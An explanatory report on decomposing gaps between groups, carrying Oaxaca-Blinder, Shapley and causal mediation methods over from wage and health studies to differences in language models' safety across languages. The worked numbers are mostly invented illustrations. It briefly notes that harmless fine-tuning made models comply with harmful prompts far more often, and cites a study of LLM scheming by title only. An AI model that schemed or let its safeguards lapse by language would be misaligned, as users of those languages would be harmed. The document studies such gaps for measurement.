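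Whether a characteristic belongs in the regression therefore depends on the question. Controlling for occupation makes sense if the question is whether employers pay men and women differently for the same job, but not if it is also about who gets which job. Oaxaca likewise asks, in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, whether people can agree on which qualifications are relevant.

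The two groups may also have too little in common to compare. An immigrant's wage may depend on age at arrival, which does not exist for people born in the country, and many computing jobs of 2000 did not exist in 1980. Even when a characteristic exists in both groups, its values may barely overlap. If everyone in group A had at least 13 years of schooling and everyone in group B had at most 12, economists could estimate what B would earn on A's line only by extending the line beyond A's data. This is especially worrying when the groups are languages, because English has so much more text than the others. Fortin and colleagues describe a method by Hugo Ñopo that calculates the explained and unexplained parts only for people who have counterparts in the other group, and reports the contribution of everyone else separately.

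Finally, the wages that group A earns now may not be what everyone would earn in a fair labour market. Fortin and colleagues give the example of trade unions. Abolishing unions would change the wages of non-union workers too, so their wages today are a poor guide to what wages would be without unions. Similarly, ending discrimination against women might change men's wages.

The unexplained part can have a causal meaning in some settings. If union and non-union workers with the same characteristics differ in no other relevant way, the unexplained part of their wage gap, calculated with non-union workers as the reference, estimates how much membership raises union members' wages, given the unions that exist. The unexplained part of a gap between men and women is harder to interpret causally, because nobody can assign people a sex and many of their characteristics are partly a result of it.

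### When the reference group reverses the conclusion

The choice of reference group hardly matters in the schooling example, where it moved the explained part from 0.20 to 0.16, but it matters more in the American data from Fortin and colleagues. With men as the reference, the unexplained part was about 15% of the wage gap and could have been due to chance. When they instead estimated a single set of coefficients for men and women together, the unexplained part was 0.092, or about 39% of the gap, and was statistically significant. It was also significant with women as the reference. They conclude that no choice is right in general, because each reference group corresponds to a different question about what would happen if one thing changed and another stayed the same.

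Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show that the choice can even change the sign of a part, so that a factor that seems to widen the gap with one reference group seems to narrow it with the other. They give an invented example with two groups of patients, H and K, whose blood pressure depends on body mass index (BMI):

| Group | Average BMI | Blood pressure line | Average blood pressure |
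|---|---|---|---|
| H, better medical care | 25 | 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI | 135.4 |
| K, worse medical care | 27 | 100.0 + 1.4 × BMI | 137.8 |

Group H's average is 2.4 units lower than group K's. With H as the reference, lower BMI explains −2.0 of the gap and leaves −0.4 unexplained, so H's better care seems to help. With K as the reference, lower BMI explains −2.8 and leaves +0.4 unexplained, so H's care seems to do harm.

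The reversal happens because the two lines cross at a BMI of 26. The numbers describe the whole population exactly, so there is no sampling error or wrong model. The unexplained part is the distance between the lines at the average BMI of whichever group is not the reference. H's line is lower at K's average of 27 and higher at H's average of 25. With a single characteristic, the unexplained part changes sign whenever the lines cross between the two averages. The explained part changes sign when the characteristic raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. With several characteristics, the combined effect of all their differences must have opposite signs in the two groups.

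To see how often this happens with real data, Quintero and colleagues compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care. They used records of 3,429 patients, including their age, type of unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. They built 139 subsets, such as patients with fast heart rates, and decomposed the gap in each with five types of model. The table shows the number of subsets where the explained or unexplained part changed sign depending on which group was the reference.

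| Model | Subsets with a sign change | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (a pretrained transformer) | 76 | 19 |

Quintero and colleagues count a sign change as significant if at least one of the two estimates differs reliably from zero, even if the other does not. Most of the linear model's 27 reversals could therefore be noise. The 139 subsets are also not independent tests, because they overlap heavily and 100 of them are random samples of the same patients.

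One subset shows how a reversal can arise. Among 816 patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, differences in characteristics explained a statistically significant 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference, they explained −0.7 points, which was not significant. The men were about four years older on average. Among women, the death rate rose by about 0.4 points with each year of age, so the extra years explain about 1.5 points of the gap when women are the reference. Among men, age made almost no difference. The choice of reference group could therefore affect whether a doctor looks for reasons why men arrive at hospital in worse condition.

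More data does not remove the problem. Quintero and colleagues also used census records of 871,849 full-time American workers to compare groups by race, sex and place of birth within individual states and industries. With linear regression, at least one part of the gap changed sign in 35 of 217 comparisons of income, and 11 of these changes were significant at the 5% level. In comparisons of health insurance coverage, at least one part changed sign in 60 of 183, and 33 of these changes were significant.

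Reversals were less common in the data than the mathematical results suggest. Those results assume that all coefficients within a fixed range are equally likely, in which case the explained part changes sign for half of all possible combinations, and the unexplained part for over 40% once there are more than a few characteristics. This treats the two groups' coefficients as unrelated, but something that raises the risk of death for men usually raises it for women too. In the hospital data, the linear model's explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets. The unexplained part cannot change sign if the group with the higher intercept gains more from its characteristics at both groups' averages, which was true of 182 of 400 comparisons in the census data but of none in the hospital data.

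Many economists avoid choosing between the groups by using a mixture of both, such as a weighted average of their coefficients or a single regression on everyone. But the choice of mixture may be no less arbitrary. Fortin and colleagues also warn that unless a single regression includes an indicator for group membership, its other coefficients will wrongly absorb part of the difference between the groups. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the results for both reference groups, which takes almost no extra work and shows readers whether the conclusion depends on the choice of group.

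### Dividing the unexplained part among characteristics

Researchers often want to know how much each characteristic contributes to the explained and unexplained parts of the gap. In a linear model, the contribution to the explained part is straightforward to calculate for a characteristic measured in units, such as years of schooling. Dividing the unexplained part among characteristics is much harder, because the result can depend on where a characteristic's scale starts.

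Suppose we count schooling from the end of secondary school, so that 12 years becomes zero. Group A's line becomes 2.20 + 0.10 × extra years, and group B's becomes 1.96 + 0.08 × extra years. These are the same lines as before and, with A as the reference, the unexplained part is still 0.24. On the original scale, the intercepts were equal and all 0.24 came from the different returns to schooling, but now all of it comes from the intercepts. Zero years of schooling is at least a meaningful starting point, but a test score may have no natural zero.

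Categories have the same problem, as Oaxaca and Michael Ransom discussed in 1999. A regression cannot estimate a separate coefficient for every industry alongside an intercept, so researchers leave one industry out and measure the others relative to it. In the American wage data, Fortin and colleagues divided jobs into four broad industries. When they left out the one with construction and transport, differences in how industries paid men and women contributed −0.092 to the unexplained part, which seemed to favour women. When they left out education and health instead, the contribution was +0.014. The intercept changed by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total stayed at 0.036.

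The total explained contribution of industry is the same whichever category economists leave out, but the contribution of each individual industry depends on that choice. Men were more likely than women to work in manufacturing, and this explained nearly three times as much of the gap when the omitted category was education and health as when it was construction and transport.

Several economists have proposed rules to remove the dependence, such as requiring the coefficients of all categories to average zero. Fortin and colleagues argue that these rules are also arbitrary and can make the results harder to interpret. They prefer to leave out a category that is meaningful for the question and comparable between studies, such as people who finished secondary school but went no further.

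### Yes-or-no outcomes and curved relationships

Many outcomes have only two values, such as whether a patient died or whether a worker has a job. The simplest approach, common in health research, is to code the two values as 0 and 1 and fit a linear regression. However, the regression can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%.

Logistic regression avoids this by fitting a line to the log-odds, and the economist Robert Fairlie developed a version of the decomposition for it. The logic is the same as before, but researchers can no longer just put average characteristics into the formula. For example, if two people have log-odds of −4 and 0, their probabilities are 1.8% and 50%, which average 26%. The probability at their average log-odds of −2 is only 12%. Researchers therefore predict a probability for each person and then average the predictions:

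explained part = average prediction of A's model for people in A − average prediction of A's model for people in B

unexplained part = average prediction of A's model for people in B − average prediction of B's model for people in B

These formulas work for any model that predicts an average outcome, including a neural network. With a linear regression, they give the original Oaxaca-Blinder result.

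A more flexible model can matter even when the outcome is not yes or no. Suppose the outcome is the square of some characteristic in both groups. Group A has two people, with values of 13 and 15, and group B has two people, with values of 11 and 13. The average outcomes are 197 and 145, a gap of 52. Since both groups follow the same curve, none of the gap should be unexplained. But a straight line through group A has a slope of 28 and one through group B has a slope of 24, so the linear decomposition gives an unexplained part of −4 with A as the reference and +4 with B. Fortin and colleagues suggest checking for this by giving more weight to people in one group who resemble the other group, then refitting the first group's line. If the slope changes a lot, the relationship is probably curved.

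### Averaging over orderings

A curved model makes it harder to divide the explained part among characteristics, because the effect of changing one can depend on the values of the others. Suppose everyone in group A has a 10% chance of being unemployed. Everyone in group B lacks a degree and lives in a region with few jobs, and each of these multiplies the odds of unemployment by three. Either one alone would raise the chance from 10% to 25%, and both together raise it to 50%.

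The gap between the groups is 40 points. If we change education first and region second, education accounts for 15 points and region for 25. If we reverse the order, region accounts for 15 and education for 25. If we change each one alone from the starting point, each accounts for 15 points, and 10 points are left unassigned. A linear regression that includes all the characteristics at once does not have this problem, because its terms add up.

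In 1999, the economist Anthony Shorrocks proposed calculating each factor's contribution in every possible order and taking the average. Here, education and region would each get 20 points. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The contributions always add up to the total, and factors that play identical roles get equal amounts. The main practical difficulty is that the number of orders grows quickly. Ten characteristics can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, although researchers can get the same result by evaluating each of the 1,024 combinations of characteristics once.

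Researchers can apply the same averaging to the choice of reference group. Changing the characteristics first and the model second gives one twofold decomposition, and the opposite order gives the other. In the schooling example, the two average to 0.18 explained and 0.26 unexplained. Quintero and colleagues object that an average can hide a disagreement between the two decompositions. In their blood pressure example, the unexplained parts are −0.4 and +0.4, which average to zero. The better medical care goes with lower blood pressure in heavier patients and higher blood pressure in lighter ones, but a reader who saw only the average would conclude that care makes no difference.

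*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) combines both kinds of averaging in a method that works with any predictive model. The researcher fits a model to each group, starts with group B's model and people, and switches each to group A's, one at a time. The change in the mean prediction from each switch is averaged over the two possible orders. Switching the people gives the composition effect, which corresponds to the explained part of the gap, and switching the model gives the structure effect, which corresponds to the unexplained part. The method then divides the composition effect among the characteristics by switching them one at a time and averaging over the possible orders. For a linear model, the explained and unexplained parts are the same as those from Oaxaca-Blinder with the average of the two groups' coefficients.

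Switching one characteristic at a time means imagining people who do not exist, such as someone with the schooling of a person in group A and the age of a person in group B. If a researcher paired people at random, some of these combinations would be absurd, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate. Koh instead pairs people across the groups so that switching changes their characteristics as little as possible overall. When the two groups have identical characteristics, this method matches each person with an identical counterpart, so switching a characteristic has no effect, as it should, which random pairing does not guarantee.

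In Koh's simulations, the method was more accurate with machine-learning models than with linear regression when relationships were curved or when the effect of one characteristic depended on another. Linear regression remained competitive when relationships were linear. The method's accuracy depends on how well the model learns the relationships in both groups, including for kinds of people who are rare in one group. The method does not divide the structure effect among characteristics, and its average over the two reference groups can hide the disagreements that Quintero and colleagues describe, as in their blood pressure example, where Koh's structure effect would be zero.

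## Applying the decomposition to languages

The steps for decomposing a wage gap also apply to a safety gap, with two languages in place of two groups of workers. The arithmetic carries over easily, but it is much harder to show that the resulting numbers measure the effects of pretraining text, capability and safety training.

### From workers to prompts

In a wage study, each observation is one worker. In a safety study, it is one model answering one prompt in one language.

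| Wage gap | Safety gap |
|---|---|
| A worker | A model's answer to one prompt |
| Group A and group B | English and another language, L |
| Log wage | Whether the answer is safe (1 or 0) |
| Years of schooling | How well the model understands the prompt |
| Extra wage per year of schooling | Extra safety per unit of understanding |

In the examples below, an answer counts as safe only if it is both harmless and relevant, like the "acceptable" answers in the joint government test. This keeps harmless nonsense from counting as safe.

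The main characteristic is capability, c, scored from 0 to 1 for each prompt. Researchers could, for example, have the model summarise a prompt several times and record the share of correct summaries. The type of harm could be another characteristic, but it explains none of the difference between two languages when both have the same translated prompts, because its average is the same in both.

Suppose that researchers fit these two lines for a model:

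safe rate in English = 0.10 + 1.00 × c

safe rate in L = 0.10 + 0.80 × c

The model's mean capability is 0.85 in English and 0.60 in L, so its safe rates are 0.95 and 0.58. The gap is 0.37, or 37 points. Writing a for the intercept, b for the slope and M for mean capability, the decomposition with English as the reference is:

gap = b(English) × [M(English) − M(L)] + {a(English) − a(L) + [b(English) − b(L)] × M(L)}

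With English coefficients, the explained part is 1.00 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the unexplained part is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. With L's coefficients, they are 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 and 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17. Capability therefore explains 68% of the gap in the first case and 54% in the second.

A developer who can take on only one project needs one number from each version of the decomposition. If the model understood L as well as English but its safety behaviour in L stayed the same, its safe rate in L would rise by 20 points. If its safety behaviour in L matched its behaviour in English but its understanding stayed the same, the rate would rise by 12 points. Doing both would add 37 points, 5 more than the sum of the two, because safer behaviour raises the rate more when the model understands more prompts.

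The lines are only approximations. The English line predicts a safe rate of 110% for a perfectly understood prompt, a common problem when fitting a linear regression to a yes-or-no outcome.

### When the unexplained part is the alignment component

Calling the 12 or 17 unexplained points the alignment component, meaning the part of the gap due to safety training, requires several assumptions. Researchers sometimes attribute even more of the gap to safety training. Anyanwu and colleagues interpret all of their positive gaps, such as a 15-point gap for Qwen3 32B in Nigerian Pidgin, as a sign that safety training in English does not transfer to Nigerian languages.

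The capability score has to capture every skill that affects safety. A model might summarise a request correctly but miss a slang term that makes the request dangerous. If the score doesn't capture that weakness, the decomposition will count the resulting unsafe answers as unexplained. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows how misleading an omitted characteristic can be. The researchers trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, and deliberately left out education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland, where education levels are higher. Most of the drop remained when they compared people with similar recorded characteristics, so it could have looked like a real difference between the two states' job markets. A new model that included education, still trained only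 on West Virginia, was 70% accurate in Maryland.

The score also has to be accurate, because random errors in a characteristic flatten the estimated slope. If a fifth of the variation in English capability scores were noise, the English slope would appear to be 0.80 instead of 1.00. The explained part would fall from 0.25 to 0.20 and the unexplained part would rise from 0.12 to 0.17, even though the model had not changed.

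The decomposition is reliable only if the relationship between capability and safety has the shape that the researchers assume. *Factors contributing to racial disparities in influenza vaccinations* decomposed a vaccination gap between Black and white Americans and left 71% of it unexplained. It lists curved relationships, omitted characteristics and different coefficients as possible sources of that 71%. More flexible models don't always solve this problem. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, show that some popular ways of splitting up a nonlinear model can assign part of a gap to the wrong source. They prove that a method avoids this error if it splits the model the same way regardless of how common each kind of input is.

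The comparison assumes that only safety training makes the two lines differ. Bad translations and judges that make more mistakes in L would break this assumption, and so could fine-tuning that has nothing to do with safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless data in nine languages. The effect on safety depended heavily on both the training language and the test language, and in some settings the models complied with harmful prompts four times as often as before.

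Finally, the decomposition requires that safety training not change capability. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, fine-tuned models in English to produce less biased and less toxic text. When the improvement carried over to other languages, the models also became worse at writing in those languages and more often answered in the wrong language. Suppose safety training in English lowered a model's capability in L from 0.65 to 0.60. On L's line, safety would fall by 4 points. The decomposition would attribute this loss to capability, although safety training caused it.

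These assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, so "unexplained by measured capability" is a more accurate name for the 12 or 17 points. Comparing the same model before and after safety training tests the training's effect more directly.

### Why one model cannot show the effect of text

The example has no separate term for pretraining text, because the amount of text in L that a given model was trained on is the same for every L prompt. A regression on those prompts therefore cannot estimate its effect. Economists would have the same problem if they tried to estimate the value of schooling in a group where everyone had left school at 16.

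Researchers can instead compare many languages within one model. But each language provides only one data point, and languages with more text also differ in other ways. *The Token Tax* (2025), for example, related ten models' accuracy on questions in five subjects to fertility, the average number of tokens per word. In all 50 regressions, accuracy was lower where fertility was higher. But fertility also tends to be higher in languages with little text, so the study concludes that the relationship probably mixes direct effects of tokenization with effects of training data.

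*DEPART* (2026) goes further in explaining differences between languages, but it covers accuracy rather than safety. Accuracy typically varied by about 8 points between languages on tests of language understanding and 9 on reasoning. Features of the languages, including script and family, accounted for 79% of this variance in language understanding and 92% in reasoning. These shares describe variation across the whole set of languages, so they don't show how many points of the gap between English and Yoruba would disappear if there were more Yoruba text to train on.

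Comparing many models trained on different amounts of text in L would provide the missing variation. But a company that collects more Bengali text probably also writes more Bengali safety examples and may train larger models. Unless researchers can measure these other differences, a regression across commercial models will mix their effects with the effect of text. Many developers also do not publish how much text they used in each language.

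### Effects that pass through capability

Text affects safety partly by making the model more capable. In causal analysis, capability is called a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. The part of text's effect that passes through capability is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

Suppose giving L as much text as English would raise mean capability in L from 0.60 to 0.80, and the remaining 0.05 gap with English has some other cause, such as the tokenizer. L's line has a slope of 0.80, so the extra text would indirectly add 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 to the safe rate by raising capability. Suppose it would also add 0.03 at any given level of capability, perhaps because it includes more warnings about dangerous activities. The total effect of text would then be 0.19.

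There are now two reasonable ways to divide the same gap, both with L as the reference:

| Source of the gap | Capability held fixed when measuring text | Capability allowed to respond to text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Capability | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Everything else | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A regression that includes both text and capability would produce the first column. Collecting text would close about half of the gap, but someone who saw only that column might conclude that this is almost useless. The first column shows what separates the two languages when the model answers, so the developer needs the second column to judge the effect of collecting text.

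In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) present a method that explicitly accounts for the order of causes. They start with a model that performs worse on one group of patients than on another. They replace that group's baseline characteristics, such as age, with the other group's. They then do the same for the relationship between baseline characteristics and other ones, such as diagnoses, and finally for the relationship between all these characteristics and the outcome. The changes in performance at the three steps add up to the total gap.

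This method would produce the second column of the table if text were the baseline characteristic, followed by capability and then safety. It works for hospital patients because both groups include people of similar ages. Within a single model, however, every L prompt is in a language with less training text than English, so there is no data from which to estimate the first step.

Another approach, from *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's performance among the distributions that shifted. According to Feng and colleagues, this approach requires researchers to know how all the variables affect one another. For languages, they would need to know how text, capability and safety training affect one another, which is the part in dispute.

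### Equalising one cause at a time

Another way to avoid confusion is to define each part of a gap by a specific change. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) did this for the wage gap between Black and white American men. The data came from a long-running survey that recorded childhood family circumstances, test scores in youth, and later wages. The initial gap in average log wages was 0.41.

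They estimated how much of the gap would remain after four hypothetical interventions. Each has an equivalent for languages if childhood circumstances correspond to the amount of text in a language and test scores correspond to capability.

| What becomes equal | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction | Equivalent for languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% | Give L as much text as English |
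| Test scores, among people with the same childhood circumstances | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% | Equalise capability between languages with the same amount of text |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% | Equalise text and capability |
| Test scores only | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% | Raise capability in L without adding text |

The second row comes from standard mediation analysis. Its 65% applies to a smaller gap than the 66% in the last row, because the analysis compares only people who grew up in similar circumstances. For languages, the analysis would cover only the gap that remains between languages with equal amounts of text, which leaves out much of what researchers want to explain.

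The last row is Jackson and VanderWeele's own contribution. They kept the link between race and childhood circumstances but gave Black men the same distribution of test scores as white men. To calculate the remaining gap, they started with the 0.11 that neither childhood circumstances nor test scores accounted for, then added about 0.03 for the part of the effect of childhood circumstances that did not pass through test scores. The result is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of 0.10.

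This intervention is the closest match to a developer improving a model's general skill in L without collecting more text. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) describes such interventions as giving members of one group values drawn at random from the other group's distribution. The model therefore does not have to understand every L prompt exactly as well as its English translation, and the analysis does not require imagining a change in a person's race or a prompt's language.

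The result can depend heavily on how researchers measure the target. When Jackson and VanderWeele equalised years of education instead of test scores, the wage gap fell by only 27%. Word counts could be a poor measure of pretraining text if much of the text in L is machine-translated or repetitive. A benchmark of school subjects may be a poor test of whether a model understands a harmful request.

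Jackson and VanderWeele also explain when an ordinary Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition gives the same answers as their method. Researchers must adjust for everything that affects both the target and the outcome, and none of these confounders can be a result of group membership or an earlier target. The second condition probably fails for languages. Harmless instruction data in L can affect both capability and safety, so it is a confounder. But developers tend to have more of it for languages with more text, so it is also partly a result of how much text there is. Jackson and VanderWeele warn against using the Oaxaca-Blinder method in this situation and provide more general formulas for three of their four interventions.

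Researchers have to decide which differences count as part of the gap. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) distinguishes "allowable" characteristics, which help define the disparity, from others that researchers adjust for only to estimate a causal effect. A health agency might compare death rates between groups after matching people on age and sex but not on income, because a difference due to poverty is part of the concern. In a safety study, the topic of a prompt seems allowable, since a language shouldn't look unsafe just because its test has more questions about weapons. The tokenizer probably isn't, because users face the same danger whether or not the tokenizer causes it.

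The alignment component can be split further, because a language may have few safety examples or may benefit less from them. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) describes a method by Yu and Elwert that separates a gap into differences in the baseline, in how many people receive a treatment, in how much the treatment helps, and in who is selected for it. If safety examples are the treatment, the second part corresponds to coverage and the third to carry-over, and these call for different remedies.

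### Causes that multiply

So far, capability and safety behaviour have mostly added up, with a small interaction. The interaction may be much larger in practice, because a model can hardly refuse a request for being harmful if it does not understand the request. A simple model of this is:

safe rate = C × A

Here C is the share of prompts the model understands, and A is the share of those that it answers safely. Prompts it does not understand count as failures.

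Suppose C is 1.0 and A is 0.95 in English, while C is 0.7 and A is 0.6 in L. The safe rates are 0.95 and 0.42, a gap of 0.53. If we first raise L's capability to the English level, the safe rate goes from 0.42 to 0.60, so capability accounts for 0.18 of the gap and alignment for the remaining 0.35. If we raise alignment first, the rate goes from 0.42 to 0.665, so alignment accounts for 0.245 and capability for 0.285.

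| Order | Capability component | Alignment component |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Alignment first | 0.285 | 0.245 |
| Shapley average | 0.2325 | 0.2975 |

The Shapley average treats the two causes evenly, but neither of its numbers is the gain a developer would get from fixing one cause first. Starting from the current model, fixing capability alone would gain 18 points, and fixing safety behaviour alone would gain 24.5.

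Reporting the interaction separately is therefore useful. In this example, 0.18 comes from capability alone, 0.245 from alignment alone and 0.105 only from improving both. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, a method from mediation analysis, makes a similar distinction. *Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women's diets?* used it to study farming and nutrition programmes in Odisha, India, separating inequality due to different participation rates, inequality due to different benefits from participating, and the joint contribution of the two.

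Taking logarithms removes the dependence on order, since the logarithm of C × A is the logarithm of C plus the logarithm of A. On this scale, capability accounts for 44% of the gap and alignment for 56%. But these shares divide the ratio of the two safe rates, not their difference in percentage points, and the method would not work the same way for unsafe rates.

Some evidence suggests that the causes interact. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the benefits of English fine-tuning transferred less to languages with less pretraining text, and that a language's share of that text predicted the transfer better than a measure of how similarly a model represents translated sentences. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that English training reduced toxicity more in languages where the model was better at matching sentences with their English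 translations. Pretraining text and capability may therefore affect A as well as C.

Both studies concern toxic text rather than refusals, but *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also found that English safety training did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same types of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. If carry-over depends on text in L, a developer could improve safety by adding such text without adding safety examples, and a formula with a fixed A would not account for this.

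### Comparing prompts that the model understands equally well

There may be no English prompts that the model understands as poorly as those in L. Wage comparisons can have the same lack of overlap. Cai and colleagues developed a method, DISDE, that deals with this by directly comparing the two groups only on examples common to both.

The method finds these shared examples by training a classifier to tell which group each example came from. Examples that are hard to classify are typical of both groups, so they get more weight. The method divides the drop in performance into three steps: from the first group's usual examples to the shared ones, from the first group to the second on the shared examples, and from the shared examples to the second group's usual ones. The middle step measures a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and the other two measure changes in the inputs.

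Suppose half the English prompts in the first example have a capability score of 0.9 and half have 0.8, while half the L prompts have 0.8 and half have 0.4. The averages are still 0.85 and 0.60, but 0.8 is the only score that occurs in both languages.

| Step | Safe rate | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All English prompts to English prompts at 0.8 | 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.05 |
| English to L, both at 0.8 | 0.90 to 0.74 | 0.16 |
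| L prompts at 0.8 to all L prompts | 0.74 to 0.58 | 0.16 |

Differences in capability account for 0.21 of the gap, and 0.16 remains at equal capability. Unlike the earlier figure of 0.12, this 0.16 does not depend on extending the English line down to a score of 0.4, where there are no English prompts. However, it applies only to prompts that the model understands well.

Researchers cannot use the raw text of the prompts to find the shared examples. A classifier would distinguish English from Yoruba almost perfectly, so it would find no overlap, and Cai and colleagues say their method is not valid without overlap. They allow other features in place of the raw inputs, which for languages could be comprehension scores, topics and types of harm.

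The result of the decomposition depends on which features are used. Cai and colleagues compared two image classifiers, both of which were less accurate on satellite images from later years. For a classifier trained in the standard way, changed inputs accounted for essentially all of the 7.4-point drop in accuracy. The other classifier had learned to produce similar internal features for old and new images. It lost about 7 points, 5.3 of which came from a changed relationship between features and labels. Training that makes a model's internal representations of L more like those of English could likewise change which part of the decomposition a safety gap is attributed to without closing the gap.

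Interpreting the middle step as an alignment component requires the same assumptions with these methods as with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The main advantage of these methods is that they show when the two languages have too few comparable prompts to support any conclusion.

### What researchers have published

Seven searches in late 2026, five of preprints and two of the wider web, found no published Oaxaca-Blinder analysis of safety gaps between languages. One could exist under another name, but researchers do not seem to use the method regularly for this purpose.

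*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* comes closest to this decomposition. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to separate a model's overall safety from the difficulty of each prompt, the general difficulty of each language, and the extra difficulty that a prompt has only in certain languages. This shows where a model is unsafe more precisely than an average does. But it does not show whether a language is difficult because of limited text, weak capability or poor safety training.

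### An experiment that would separate the causes

To identify all three components, researchers would have to vary each cause experimentally while holding the others fixed. The best design is a factorial experiment, in which they train a model for every combination of levels of the three causes. With two levels of each cause, this requires eight kinds of model.

Researchers can remove text from a high-resource language, since they cannot create billions of words of natural text in a low-resource one. For example, they could pretrain one model on all the available Indonesian text and another on 1% of it, replacing the rest with other text so that both models train for equally long.

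Capability is harder to change because it is a result of training, not an input. Researchers could raise it without adding pretraining text by fine-tuning on harmless Indonesian questions and answers. But fine-tuning can also affect safety in other ways, so they should also test a second method, such as a better tokenizer. If the two methods raise capability equally but affect safety differently, at least one of them affects safety through something besides capability.

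To test the effect of safety training, one version of the model would learn from English refusals only, and another from a mix of English and Indonesian refusals, with the same total number of examples. A third version with no safety examples would show how much of the gap existed before safety training.

Suppose the eight main models had these safe rates in Indonesian:

| Pretraining text | Extra capability training | English safety examples only | Indonesian safety examples too |
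|---|---|---|---|
| Little | No | 36% | 54% |
| Little | Yes | 42% | 63% |
| Much | No | 64% | 72% |
| Much | Yes | 72% | 81% |

The best model's safe rate in Indonesian is 45 points higher than the worst model's. Averaged over all six orders in which the three factors can be added, text accounts for 23.3 of these points, extra capability training for 7.8 and Indonesian safety examples for 13.8, with a small difference due to rounding. If the safe rate in English were 85% for every model, the full gap would be 49 points, and 4 of them would be unexplained.

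The individual cells are more informative than the averages. Indonesian safety examples add 18 points when there is little Indonesian text but only 8 when there is a lot, because English safety training already carries over better in the second case. The top row applies to developers who cannot get more text, and in that row safety examples help three times as much as capability training.

In this design, the text component includes whatever capability the text creates. To separate direct and indirect effects, researchers would also have to measure comprehension in every model and assume that nothing else affects both comprehension and safety.

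The experiment would need several languages, since Indonesian with most of its text removed is still written in the Latin alphabet and has many loanwords from European languages. Results might also differ for larger models. Because two training runs with the same settings can produce somewhat different models, researchers should repeat each combination. With three repetitions, the eight combinations would take 24 rounds of later training. They would need only six pretraining runs if the tokenizer stays the same, because models pretrained on the same text can share a base model.

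Pretraining even six models of a useful size is expensive. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) call full retraining with and without safety data prohibitively expensive, so they ran a smaller comparison. They trained two copies of a base model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy's training mixture also included 20,000 other harmless instructions, while the other's included 20,000 English safety examples. Any systematic difference between the copies must come from those 20,000 examples.

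They used the pair to study how safety training affects helpfulness, but the same design can measure its effect on unsafe answers in each language. The design can't measure the effect of pretraining text, because both copies had the same base model. They also had to leave out Korean because their models wrote degenerate text in it. Even a carefully controlled test of safety training therefore needs models with a minimum level of capability in the language.

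## Pretraining data: what the amount of text in a language explains

To estimate how much of a safety gap comes from pretraining data, researchers need to know how much text in each language the model learned from. Developers rarely publish this. For example, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, had to infer the share of each language in one Qwen3 model's training data from reports on other Qwen models. Even a published figure can mislead, because "amount" can mean bytes, tokens or content, and a language can have a lot of one and little of another.

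### Bytes, tokens and content

Developers often report the size of their training data in bytes. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while characters in other scripts take two to four. Some scripts partly make up for this by expressing more with each character, as Chinese does. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured the overall effect, which they call the byte premium:

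byte premium of L = bytes needed for a text in L ÷ bytes needed for the same text in English

Researchers have calculated byte premiums for 1,155 languages from translated texts. Burmese has a byte premium of 5.10, so a Burmese text takes about five times as many bytes as its English translation. Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

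Measuring text in bytes can distort estimates of how much of a safety gap comes from the amount of pretraining data. Suppose a model is less safe in Georgian than in a Latin-script language with the same number of bytes in the pretraining data. A researcher who compares bytes would conclude that the amount of text explains none of the difference, although the model may have seen only a quarter as much content in Georgian.

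Dividing by the byte premium may overcorrect, though. Standard file compression reduces a premium of 4.0 to about 1.7, because much of the extra length is repetitive. Tokenizers also merge repetitive byte sequences, so the premium may be smaller once text is tokenized. Arnett and colleagues found that each language's adjusted share of the training data predicted benchmark scores better than its reported share, but the improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

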